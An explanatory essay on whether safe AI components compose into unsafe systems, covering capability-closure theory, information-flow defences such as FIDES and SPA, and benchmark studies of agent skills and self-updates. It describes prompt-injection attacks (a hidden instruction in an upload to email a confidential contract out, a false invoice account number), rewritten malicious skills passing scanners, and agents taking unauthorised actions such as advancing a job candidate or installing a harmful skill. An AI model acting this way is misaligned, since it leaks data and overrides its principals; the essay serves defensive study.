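| 3 | Best price and visa check | Book a flight |
| 3 | Best price | Book a hotel |
| 4 | Flight booking and hotel booking | Issue an itinerary |
| 4 | Flight booking | Quote for insurance |
| 4 | Hotel booking | Recommend local activities |
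| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking and insurance | Offer a discounted package |

A sixth round adds nothing, so the closure contains twelve capabilities.

The analyst then marks some capabilities as forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of these. Spera's theorem states that two sets can each be safe although their union is not. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Only f is forbidden. In the office assistant, u₁ could be reading outsiders' files, u₂ sending email without approval, and f leaking a contract. If one agent has u₁ and another has u₂, then:

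cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent is safe alone, but together they can reach f. This has the same structure as the example of Bob and the bank account.

Such a failure requires a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had only one input, any capability in the closure would trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. One of the two agents would have held that capability, so that agent could have reached the forbidden result alone.

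A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), gives a more realistic example from telecoms. One set of capabilities handles billing and another handles payments, and each is safe on its own. When the sets are combined, one capability from each triggers a rule whose result violates the payment card industry's security standard. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), treats prompt injection as the injection of a capability, so an attacker might supply the missing input.

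### How hard it is to check

A computer can check one configuration quickly. Spera's algorithm takes time proportional to n + mk for n capabilities and m rules with at most k inputs each, because it processes each capability once and marks each input of each rule at most once. For 100 capabilities and 1,000 rules with three inputs each, that is about 3,100 basic steps. Spera also shows that deciding whether a system has any capability it can reach only by using a joint rule is P-complete. A computer can therefore answer the question efficiently but probably cannot gain much by dividing the work among many processors.

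Two of the paper's other results are mistaken, although the main theorem does not depend on them. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations that become safe if any one member is removed. Spera states that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make it a problem with no known efficient solution. But an analyst can recognise a minimal unsafe set of ten capabilities with eleven closure calculations. One confirms that the whole set is unsafe, and the other ten confirm that removing any one member makes it safe. Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets, however, can take very long. If an attack has twenty stages and either of two capabilities is enough for each stage, there are more than a million ways to complete it.

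The other mistaken result is that a new capability never adds more to a large system than to a smaller one within it, a property called submodularity. Spera's own proof contains a counterexample. Adding u₂ to an empty system adds one capability, but adding it to a system that already has u₁ adds two, u₂ and f. Spera uses submodularity to guarantee that acquiring capabilities one at a time, always taking the most useful next, gives a nearly optimal result, so that guarantee fails too.

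### What the 42.6% measures

Spera examined 900 records in which AI systems used several tools, drawn from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench), at least one step had a joint dependency, meaning that it needed two or more capabilities together. An automated rule identified these dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may have systematically counted too many or too few, since the only check on it so far is agreement between annotators on a tenth of the records.

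Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how often systems fail. Most joint dependencies are probably harmless, like needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary. The Paris example has four rules with more than one input and no forbidden capability. Spera says the data show that joint dependencies are common, not that any particular safety incident occurred.

A second figure, 38.2%, is easier to misread. It is how often a conventional workflow planner violated the joint condition when Spera tested it on records with joint dependencies. These were planning errors, not security breaches. In a follow-up paper, Spera describes them as cases where two safe sets combined to reach a forbidden state, and attributes the 42.6% to a telecoms deployment instead of the two benchmarks, but the original paper supports neither claim.

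### An old idea in security

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. In 1999 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees, diagrams in which some steps succeed only if several others do. In 2005 Xinming Ou and colleagues at Princeton presented MulVAL, a program that works out how flaws on several machines combine into one attack. MulVAL's rules are written in Datalog, the logic language that Spera's follow-up paper uses to restate the capability model.

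Security researchers have also asked since the 1970s whether a system's access rules could ever give someone a right they should not have. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer this for every possible system. Algorithms can answer more restricted versions of the question, but these can still be hard to compute. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) finds that the question is coNP-complete for a modern access-control model under mild assumptions. Under further realistic assumptions, the paper's algorithm is much faster than brute force.

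Spera's check is fast partly because the model is simple. It has a fixed list of capabilities, and a system never loses one that it has gained, so in the model, adding something to an unsafe system can never make it safe. The model therefore describes safeguards poorly. In an earlier invented example, adding an approval step to an assistant with an email tool reduced its leak risk from 4% to 1.5%. An analyst using Spera's model would have to represent the approval step by deleting a rule, and could not represent the remaining 1.5% because the basic model has no probabilities.

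This history weakens the claim that the theorem is new but supports its practical advice. Security teams already look for attacks that combine several flaws in ordinary networks, and they have little reason to stop when the network contains AI agents. However, an attack graph tool such as MulVAL needs a list of the flaws on each machine as well as rules for combining them, so an organisation that stopped assessing components would have no flaws to put into the graph.

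### Possible and likely

The theorem proves that two safe sets *can* be unsafe together, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. If no rule leads to a forbidden capability, every combination is safe. Someone who favors adding up component risks can therefore accept the theorem and still expect dangerous combinations to be rare enough to cover with a small allowance in the risk budget. Only measurements of assembled systems can show whether they are that rare.

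Supporters of the whole-system view can reasonably reply that attackers do not choose combinations at random. Suppose a product has 45 possible pairs of components and one pair is dangerous. If accidents struck pairs at random, they would hit the dangerous one about 2% of the time. An attacker can try one pair after another until something works, then use the same attack on every customer. The share of combinations that are dangerous is therefore a poor predictor of the share of attacks that will exploit one. But that does not make every possible combination urgent, because the attacker still has to find the dangerous pair and the result has to be worth the effort.

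### What "emergent" means here

The position would be much stronger if the behaviour of assembled systems were unpredictable in principle, which philosophers call strong emergence. In David Chalmers's version, a phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. A weakly emergent phenomenon, in Mark Bedau's sense, does follow from the parts and their interactions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step.

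Darius and colleagues use a different classification, by Jochen Fromm, based largely on feedback. In simple emergence, as in a mechanical watch, the whole has no feedback to its parts. In weak emergence the whole also influences the parts, which can stabilise the system or drive it out of control, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Another type involves many such loops at once. Strong emergence produces entirely new kinds of system, such as life or culture. Darius and colleagues leave out strong emergence because they know of no multi-agent system that shows it.

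There is also little reason to expect strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. AI components are software, so an engineer who reproduced every input, setting and random number could in principle rerun them and get the same result. People and attackers are harder to predict, but that is just as true for an assessor who studies one component at a time.

Spera uses "emergent" in a still weaker sense, for any capability that the system can reach only by using a joint rule. The discounted package in the Paris example is emergent in this sense, although somebody designed it. Anyone who has the rules for one of Spera's systems can calculate its emergent capabilities in advance, so they are unknown only until someone checks.

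The rules for a real agent are hard to list. Nobody can write down every text that might lead a language model to misuse an email tool, and a closure calculation finds only what follows from the listed rules. Bedau's sense fits this situation best, because often the only practical way to learn what an assembled agent will do is to run it. This is a good reason to test whole systems, but it doesn't show that component tests are uninformative or that a whole-system test will find the failures that matter.

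### What would count against it

Perrow's theory was hard to test. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which looked complex and tightly coupled but had very good safety records. A defender of Perrow could always answer that the accident had not happened yet, or that the system was less tightly coupled than it seemed. In 1999 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised the theory for not defining complexity and coupling clearly enough to measure.

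One testable version of the whole-system position is that component reports, as assessors write them today, leave out a large part of the risk. Researchers could test this on several dozen different AI products. One team would use only the component reports to predict which losses can occur and how often. A second team would make the same predictions but also see how the components connect. A third would attack the assembled products. If the first team's predictions were about as good as the third team's findings, whole-system testing would rarely be worth doing. If the first team did badly and the second did well, the position would be right that today's reports are inadequate, but assessors could fix this with better reports instead of testing the whole system. The position would gain the most support if the third team kept finding serious losses that both other teams had missed.

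Much of the dispute with those who add component risks disappears once both sides state their claims carefully. An analyst can use STPA or an attack graph to find the combined attacks, estimate the expected loss from each, and add the results. The two sides still partly disagree about whether separate component scores are good enough for routine decisions, such as whether to install a new tool.

Another difficulty with the whole-system position is deciding where the system ends. The electricity company's assistant depends on a supplier, which depends on a model developer, and the grid connects to neighbouring grids. No assessor can test all of that together, so every assessment of a "whole" system treats something large as a component and makes assumptions about how it will behave. STPA partly addresses this, because analysts can follow the control structure outwards from a loss until the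 connections become too weak to matter. This works only if some connections are weak, and engineers may have to weaken them in a product where any text can influence any action.

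## The case that safe composition can be designed

Engineers choose what the parts of a system can pass to one another, so they can rule out some combinations. Supporters of the third position accept that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but they blame the interfaces between the parts and think engineers can fix these wherever the fix is worthwhile. In the hypothetical office assistant, 14 of the 20 percentage points of leak risk came from attacks in which text in an outsider's file determined what the assistant emailed. If engineers closed that path completely, the risk would fall to 6%, and adding the separate effects would again give the correct risk.

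### Non-interference

The theory began with government systems that handled secret and public information together. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a test called non-interference. A system passes if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs never changes the public outputs. Public users can then learn nothing about the secret inputs.

This definition works only for systems whose inputs determine their outputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes a more general requirement called deducibility security. What a public user sees must never let them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

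Such properties can disappear when engineers connect two systems, as McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Brackin, McCullough and colleagues give a small example. Program A counts the secret messages it sends and receives. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", and then "odd" or "even" according to the count. A may send extra secret messages at any time before it stops, so either word is possible whatever messages other people sent, and a public listener learns nothing about those messages. Program B works the same way, except that it stops counting when it receives "stop" from outside.

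An engineer could connect the two so that each program's secret messages go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. If they then exchange three messages, both count three and announce "odd". If somebody outside also sends A one secret message, A counts four and announces "even" while B still announces "odd". Without outside messages the two words always match, so a mismatch reveals that somebody outside has sent one, which neither program revealed by itself.

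McCullough's remedy was a stronger property called restrictiveness. Among other things, it requires that a secret input arriving just before a public input make no difference to what public users can see afterwards. B fails this requirement because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes its announcement, and B has no time to send another message that might hide the change. One repair is to make B choose "odd" or "even" at random. A mismatch then reveals nothing, and the connected pair is secure again, but B's announcement no longer gives any information about its count. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents the general result that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

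### Why feedback is difficult

Some ways of connecting systems are safer than others. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares four security properties under three arrangements. All four survive when two systems run side by side without exchanging anything. They also survive in a cascade, where the first system's output feeds the second, provided both systems have the property. Only two are guaranteed to survive when the second system also sends output back to the first.

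These properties require certain runs of the system to be possible, so that a public user can't rule out what happened in secret. Feedback eliminates many runs because messages must fit together in both directions at every step. In one of McLean's calculations, two components that each leak nothing leak about a sixth of a bit per output when connected with feedback.

Separability, the strongest of the four properties, survives all three arrangements. It is also restrictive, because it requires secret and public activity to be independent in both directions. A system with this property could not, for example, record public users' actions in an audit file and send the file out on a secret channel. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that non-interference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it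 even with feedback.

McLean advised avoiding feedback whenever possible, but an ordinary AI agent depends on feedback because the model reads each tool's result before choosing its next command.

### Ideal services and contracts

Universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001, is a standard for cryptographic protocols that stay secure inside any larger system. It compares a protocol with an ideal service in which a fully trusted party does the same job. For every attack on the protocol, there must be an attack on the ideal service that looks the same to any outside program that supplies the inputs and sees the outputs. That program could be any larger system, so engineers can replace the ideal service with the protocol without creating new dangers. The standard is hard to meet. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in the same year that, without some trusted setup, two parties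 cannot meet it even for a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.

Assume-guarantee contracts are closer to everyday engineering. Each component guarantees something if its surroundings behave in a stated way. The email tool might guarantee that it never sends to an address chosen by an outsider, provided that every address it receives comes from an employee or the customer directory. An engineer then checks that whatever supplies the addresses guarantees that they come from those sources.

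Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out a principle for combining such contracts, but McLean points out that it covers only requirements that someone can check on a single run. Checking secrecy requires comparing runs. For example, a program that might produce any output, whatever the secret is, reveals nothing about it. A second program that always outputs the secret leaks it completely, even though each of its runs could also have come from the first program.

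### Separating the plan from the data

Agent designers have borrowed two ideas from this older work. They track where each piece of data came from and what the agent may use it for, and they limit how far untrusted text can influence the agent's actions.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, does both. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that one language model turns the user's request into a program and never sees the data the program handles. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values to the program. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and each tool has a policy that checks this record before the tool runs.

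Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model plan as it goes. It labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted. If the assistant combines two documents, only people who may read both can read the result, and the result is trusted only if both documents are. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the data to another tool without reading it.

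When the next action has to depend on untrusted text, FIDES can put a question about the text to a separate model and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose an employee wants to email a price list only if a supplier's letter confirms a delivery date. The planner receives only "yes" or "no", so an attacker who wrote the letter could cause or prevent the email but could not choose its recipient.

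Girrens and Wang's SPA, from August 2026, is stricter. Its planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels at every step, and nothing the agent reads later can change the plan. SPA also keeps the labels on data it stores for later requests. In their example, a user asks for an invoice on Monday and tells the agent to pay it on Tuesday, but an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. A fixed plan does not help, because the user does want the invoice paid, but the label can help because it still marks the account number as untrusted on Tuesday.

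Other recent work extends the approach. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies information-flow control to privacy leaks, and *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) concerns an agent's permissions when software compresses its earlier context.

### The office assistant under such a design

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email Acme, a customer, the current price list and a summary of the delivery terms in Acme's latest upload. An attacker has hidden an instruction in that upload to send a confidential contract to an outside address. A design with SPA's fixed plan and FIDES's more flexible rules for email would work like this:

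1. The planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but no documents. It writes a plan to fetch the price list, Acme's address and the upload, summarise the delivery terms, and send the email.
2. Software labels the data. The price list and the address come from staff, so they are trusted. The upload is untrusted. Acme may read all three.
3. The software checks the plan against the email policy. The address must be trusted, and the recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. The plan passes.
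4. A separate model with no tools reads the upload and writes the summary. Even if it follows the attacker's instruction, it can only put the wrong words in the summary. The plan has no step that fetches a contract, and the upload cannot add one.

Under SPA's own rule, the request would fail at step 3 if the email tool required trusted inputs, because a single untrusted input blocks the tool. A FIDES policy can require a trusted address while accepting untrusted text in the message.

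Even the flexible rule blocks some reasonable requests. If the employee asks the assistant to write to a new contact named in Acme's upload, the address is untrusted, so somebody has to approve it before the assistant can send the email.

### What the protection costs

Girrens and Wang measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. They also made a version that splits each task into several requests, so the agent has to reuse earlier results. The attacks place instructions in the data that tools return.

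| Test of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test, the label checks stopped the four attacks out of 949 that still succeeded without them, but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. About 53% of runs ended when the checks rejected the plan, usually because it passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, so a stronger one might complete more tasks, but the rule would be just as strict.

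The benchmark probably understates the benefit of labels, so the trade-off may be better than it looks. A fixed plan already stops most injected instructions, and labels matter most against false data, such as the invoice's account number. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of threats that lie dormant between requests. Also, in two of the remaining successes in the several-request test, SPA had already rejected the plan.

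SPA can also hide the tools' descriptions from the planner, in case an attacker has tampered with them. When it did this without label checks, it completed only 14.1% of single-request tasks, mainly because it often failed to match the abilities in its plan to real tools.

Costa and colleagues report a better trade-off for FIDES, which stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when given suitable policies. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With policies turned off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. The two studies used different models and policies, so their figures don't show which design is better. *Environment Steering* (2026) also uses data-flow control to try to make agents both safer and more useful.

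A company can compare this cost with the risk it removes. In the earlier example, the attack that needed both uploads and unapproved email had an expected loss of £14,000 a year. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a year, label checks stop it completing 24% of them, and each blocked request costs £5 of an employee's time. The checks then cost £12,000 a year, so they are barely worthwhile. Applying them only to requests that involve outsiders' files would cost less and still block the attack, as long as those files kept their labels in the assistant's memory.

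### Restrictions inside a model

Engineers can also restrict the model itself. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) gave a small language model 84 internal controls, each with ten levels, so that an operator could weaken different abilities for different users. They built separate profiles to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If two profiles apply to a user, each control is set to the lower of their two levels.

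Vanagas and colleagues prove that a combined profile suppresses each subject at least as well as the separate profiles do, if lowering the controls never makes the model more accurate. That assumption doesn't always hold for individual settings, since lowering a single control raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. But the assumption is needed only for comparing a combined profile with the profiles that went into it, and in those comparisons it nearly held. On test questions not used to choose the profiles, combining them never restored more than 2.4 points of accuracy, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

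Usefulness did not combine so well. In the experiment, the model answered 92 general science questions correctly with either the biology or the chemistry profile alone, but got three of them wrong when the two were combined. This can happen even when the profiles' effects on the model's internal scoring add exactly. Suppose the right answer leads the alternatives by 10 points, and each profile reduces that lead by 6. Either profile alone leaves a lead of 4, so the answer stays right, but together they produce a deficit of 2, and the answer is wrong. Two profiles that do no visible damage separately could therefore reduce accuracy on such questions from 100% to zero when combined.

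The security result concerns fairly weak restrictions. On the same unused test questions, the biology profile removed only 3.8 of the 40.1 points by which the model beat guessing, and the cybersecurity profile removed none. Every combination of the three profiles also reduced fluency beyond the researchers' limit. The proof also doesn't cover users who pool their answers. If one user's profile blocks only biology and another's blocks only chemistry, each can get the blocked answers from the other.

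### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee covers only the property that its designers stated. FIDES prevents secret data from flowing directly to people who are not allowed to read it, but an observer might still learn something from the order in which the agent uses its tools. If the agent emails the legal team only about contracts worth more than £1 million, anyone who sees that it sent an email learns something about the contract. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because full non-interference would in effect stop an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read something secret. SPA checks whether secret data influences which steps run, but it does not cover lower-level side channels or attacks by the user who makes the request.

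Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them correct. Suppose the company labelled its whole document store as trusted when only staff could add files, and forgot to change the label when it later let suppliers add files too. In FIDES, the planning model would then read the suppliers' files directly, and the combined attack could work again. SPA's planner would still not see the files, but a false address in one of them could pass the check on the email tool. CaMeL's separate policies for each tool can make finer distinctions, but Girrens and Wang note that its guarantees then depend on every policy being correct and complete.

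Companies that cannot restrict all these paths in advance can add a guard that checks new skills for conflicts, or monitor interactions while the system runs. However, Natanzi and Tang (2026) conclude in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that defences against single attacks rarely combine to protect the whole system, and list compositional security as an open problem.

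None of these designs guarantees that the model will use its permitted actions well. The planning model may misunderstand the request and choose the wrong customer, whose address is trusted just as much as the right customer's. The model that reads Acme's upload may also rely on a false statement in it and put the wrong delivery terms in the summary. The assistant would then send Acme the error in an email that had passed every check.

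## Do components that are safe alone become unsafe together?

Only experiments with running agents can show how often safe components become unsafe together, which Spera's theorem does not establish. The most useful experiments run the same agent with neither of two components, with each one alone, and with both. These four versions match the four cells of the office assistant table, so the results can be used directly in the interaction formula.

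### Updates that conflict by accident

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the example of Bob and the bank account, used this design to study agents that update themselves. These agents learn from earlier tasks by saving notes to their memory, revising their prompts, or adding skills and tools. The researchers generated the updates with existing self-improvement methods, without an attacker or any planted malicious text.

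Each test case combined one user request with two updates to different components. A case was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and still able to do the task. Without this rule, harm caused by one update could be mistaken for harm caused by the combination. If the agent broke a safety rule with both updates in place, the researchers examined its tool calls and their effects for evidence that the violation required both updates.

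| Benchmark | Cases tested | Eligible | Failures | Share of eligible cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Some failures appeared only when three updates were combined. To test for these, the researchers ran the agent with all eight combinations of the updates, and counted a case as eligible only if the agent stayed safe and useful with every smaller combination. All three updates together caused a violation in 15 of 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. Testing the updates only singly and in pairs would have missed all 18 violations.

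### Why the rates differ

The eligibility rule explains much of the gap between 14% and 1.5%. Only 26% of the AgentDojo cases and 6% of the Agent-SafetyBench cases were eligible, compared with 91% on Agent Security Bench, largely because the researchers had screened the Agent Security Bench updates beforehand. They made 235 packages of updates and kept the 174 in which the original agent and the agent with each update on its own completed the task without calling a newly added tool. The three rates are much closer as shares of all the cases tested, as the last column of the table shows.

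The tasks also differed widely between benchmarks. The AgentDojo cases used 60 versions of one banking request to calculate a refund, with one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update. Every case included the same tool update, so the 22 failures may come from only a few underlying conflicts. Agent Security Bench covered 47 tasks for ten agents, in fields from law to aerospace. The Agent-SafetyBench figure is very imprecise, since 2 failures in 11 cases are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 52%, even if the cases are independent.

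Zhang and colleagues did not try to estimate how common these failures are in deployed agents, and their results can't show it. They also used only one model, Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model from 2025.

### Chance or interaction?

Language models can behave differently when given the same task twice, and Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating their runs. Chance variation could therefore look like an interaction between updates. Suppose every run had a 14% chance of a violation, whatever the updates. Then 0.86³ = 64% of cases would be safe in the first three runs and therefore eligible. Of those, 14% would fail on the fourth run, which is the same rate as in the AgentDojo result.

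The three-way results are some evidence against this explanation. A three-way case needs seven acceptable runs instead of three, so a 14% chance of a random violation per run should cut the eligible share from 26% to about 14%, but it stayed at 26%. The comparison is rough because the pairs and triples are different sets of cases, but it suggests that the AgentDojo failures were not due to chance alone. The same check is inconclusive for Agent Security Bench, where a 1.5% chance of a random violation per run would lower the eligible share by only about 6%. The share fell from 91% to 85%.

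Repeating each run is a better solution. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, did this with pairs of skills in which one finds something, such as a device or a file, and the other can act on it. They tested 150 pairs on nine models, with five runs for each version of each case. On average, the agent caused harm in 0% of runs with neither skill, 0% with the first, 1.4% with the second and 33.6% with both. The interaction effect is therefore:

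33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 percentage points

Chance can't explain a difference this large over so many runs. However, Xie and colleagues' scoring made the low figures for single skills almost inevitable. They counted a run as harmful only if the second skill acted on the same target that the first had found, which an agent with one skill can hardly do. The experiment measures how often models complete a harmful chain when they have both skills, but it provides little evidence about whether each skill is safe alone.

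The results varied widely between models. With the same skills and requests, DeepSeek-V4 completed the chain in 91.5% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. But one test is not enough to show that a model is resistant. In a second experiment, one skill gave a favourable security review before a user asked the agent to install a harmful skill. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in none of 401 trials without the review and in all 401 with it. The average installation rate across five models rose from 1.1% to 83.9%.

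### When the request does the damage

A model may take a harmful action that seems to result from a pair of skills but that it would have taken without them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tested this by giving six models the same harmful request, to download a program and run it, and changing only the installed skills. Each model received the request three times in each condition.

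| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill | 11 of 18 |
| Both | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills, yet the interaction formula gives 11 − 12 − 11 + 17 = 5 runs out of 18, a positive effect of about 28 percentage points. The effect is positive because each skill alone reduced compliance and having both reduced it hardly any further. With so few runs, the figure could be due to chance, but it shows that a positive interaction effect does not establish that safe parts became unsafe together. To establish that, an experiment also needs something like Zhang and colleagues' eligibility rule.

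The models had no working tools, so this test measured whether they would comply. A model that complies still needs the means to act, and installing skills can supply them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the skills determine what an agent could do and the model determines whether the agent does it.

### Adding approved skills to a working agent

In *CoSA* (October 2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues studied an attacker who adds a few skills to a company's agent without changing its existing skills or permissions. They first looked for conflicts among skills that were already public. They wrote 60 tasks that named the skills or steps to use, and ran each task once with all the skills it needed and once with just one of them. The agent violated the task's policy in 41 of the 60 runs with all the skills and in 5 of the runs with one. It completed 55 tasks in both conditions.

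This comparison is less complete than the four-way design. Zheng and colleagues ran only one skill from each task by itself, so another skill might have caused some of the 41 violations on its own.

The researchers found four recurring ways for skills to conflict:

- Information loses its restrictions when a skill summarises or repackages it.
- A skill converts restricted material into a format that an outward-facing tool accepts.
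- The agent treats a score or recommendation as permission to act.
- Information or approval meant for one recipient, record or action ends up applied to another.

In one of their cases, one skill assessed a job candidate, a second recommended the next stage, and a third could update the recruitment database. The agent moved the candidate to a final interview because of the recommendation, although nobody had authorised the change.

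Zheng and colleagues then used a language model to write new skills that could take part in such conflicts. They added two or three to each of four collections of 49 to 73 public skills, for recruiting, finance, IT and general business. Every skill had passed a scan of its instructions and code. The researchers wrote 288 ordinary business tasks before creating the additions, and let the agent choose which skills to use. Across five models and three harnesses, the share of runs with violations rose from 35.02% to 58.45%. It rose in all 15 combinations of model and harness, by 8 to 35 percentage points.

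Adding skills did not always increase the risk. In one harness, OpenClaw, the researchers also tried other additions of the same size:

| Skills added to the original collection | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| Ordinary skills, chosen at random | 26.4% |
| The attackers' skills, chosen at random | 43.4% |
| The attackers' skills, chosen to cover the most opportunities | 54.2% |

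The ordinary skills lowered the rate by 5.6 points, though this comes from a single random draw.

The agents already broke policy in a third of runs before the skills were added, so the main result mostly shows unsafe systems getting worse. The 2,807 runs that complied with the policy before the additions address the question more closely. In 1,162 of the matching runs afterwards, or 41%, the agent violated the policy. Even there, "approved" means only that a scanner found nothing wrong with a skill. The researchers did not measure how much each added skill would have raised the violation rate by itself.

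Each task ran only once in each condition, so chance may explain some individual changes, but it can't explain the overall increase. If the additions had made no difference, about as many runs should have changed from violation to compliance as from compliance to violation, but 150 changed to compliance and 1,162 to violation. Zheng and colleagues traced every new violation to a link between skills that involved one of their additions, after GPT-5 proposed the link in each case. This is surprising given the 150 changes in the opposite direction, and their test for links may give false positives.

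### What the guard stopped

Zheng and colleagues also built a guard that works much like the labels in FIDES. Before the agent sends data, changes a record or runs code, the guard checks whether the information may go to that destination and whether somebody has authorised that exact action. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and GPT-5 interprets the ambiguous ones.

The researchers tested the guard on the 72 recruiting tasks with five models, for 360 runs in total. Violations fell from 235 runs (65.28%) to 24 (6.67%). On matching tasks with proper authorisation, the share that agents completed within the rules barely changed, from 66.67% to 65.00%. The guard wrongly blocked an action in 12 of those 360 runs, all with DeepSeek-V4 or MiniMax-M3.

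The guard's blocks account for only part of the improvement. It correctly blocked a harmful action in 115 runs and missed one in 24, so it caught 83% of the runs in which the agent tried something harmful. In the other 221 runs, the agent took no effective harmful action. Without the guard, only 125 runs had ended without a violation. Successful blocks therefore don't explain 96 of the 211 avoided violations. The most extreme case is Qwen3.6, whose violations fell from 40 to none although the guard blocked only two of its runs. Requests for confirmation may have stopped some of the other actions, or the agents may have behaved differently the second time. The guard's 83% catch rate is therefore a better guide to its reliability than the overall fall in violations.

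### How many pairs are dangerous?

Wang and colleagues estimated how common dangerous pairs are among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They defined ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. More than half of the skills, 869, appeared to have such a combination alone, so a check on individual skills would flag them. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and a keyword scanner flagged 22% of those.

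Most of the flags were false alarms. By one human reviewer's judgment of a sample of 200, about one in five was a real risk, after weighting the results by how common each combination was. "Real" here means plausible, since nobody attacked all these pairs. The one-in-five rate suggests about 4% of the pairs, or some 8,600, are risky. This estimate assumes that a pair's flags are either all right or all wrong, and the reviewer had seen two language models' verdicts before judging the flags.

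Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, also from October, ran selected pairs to see what happened. From 4,000 public skills, they picked 70 pairs for each of eight attacks. The two skills in a pair had to supply complementary abilities that the attack needed. In one example, the first skill loads settings that include access keys, and the second sends whatever data it receives to an outside service. The researchers compared these pairs with two other selections, using requests that described only a harmless task:

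| How the pairs were chosen | Attacks that succeeded, skills unchanged | After rewriting both skills |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| For relevance to the attack | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| For complementary abilities | 17.0% | 52.3% |

The unchanged pairs are the better evidence about existing public skills. For the last column, an automated process rewrote the skills using the results of failed attempts, until the attack worked or the attempts ran out. Three scanners still passed an average of 92% to 97% of the rewritten skills. One of them was also used to help select the rewrites, which partly explains its high pass rate, but the other two are independent checks.

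Success rates again depended heavily on the wording of the request and the choice of model. When the request included hints that helped connect the two skills, attacks with unchanged pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini. Zhou and colleagues looked for pairs that would work, so 17% is an estimate of how often an informed attacker might succeed with one attempt. The 3.1% for random pairs is closer to the rate for skills that a user happens to install together, although real users don't install skills at random.

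### Two harmless steps in ordinary software

A flaw in n8n, a popular program for automating office workflows, is a cleaner example because no language model's choices are involved. When a company builds a form with several pages in n8n, one stage inserts what a visitor typed on the first page into a later page, and the next stage calculates any formulas on that page. The first stage handles the visitor's words as plain text, while the second is designed for formulas written only by the company. In sequence, they let a stranger submit a formula that n8n would run.

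Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, conclude that neither stage is vulnerable by itself. They work at Pillar Security, the firm that researched the flaw. They describe a gradual loss of caution in which each stage treats its input as being as trustworthy as its own surroundings. This resembles the first conflict in Zheng and colleagues' list, except that it happens every time the conditions are met.

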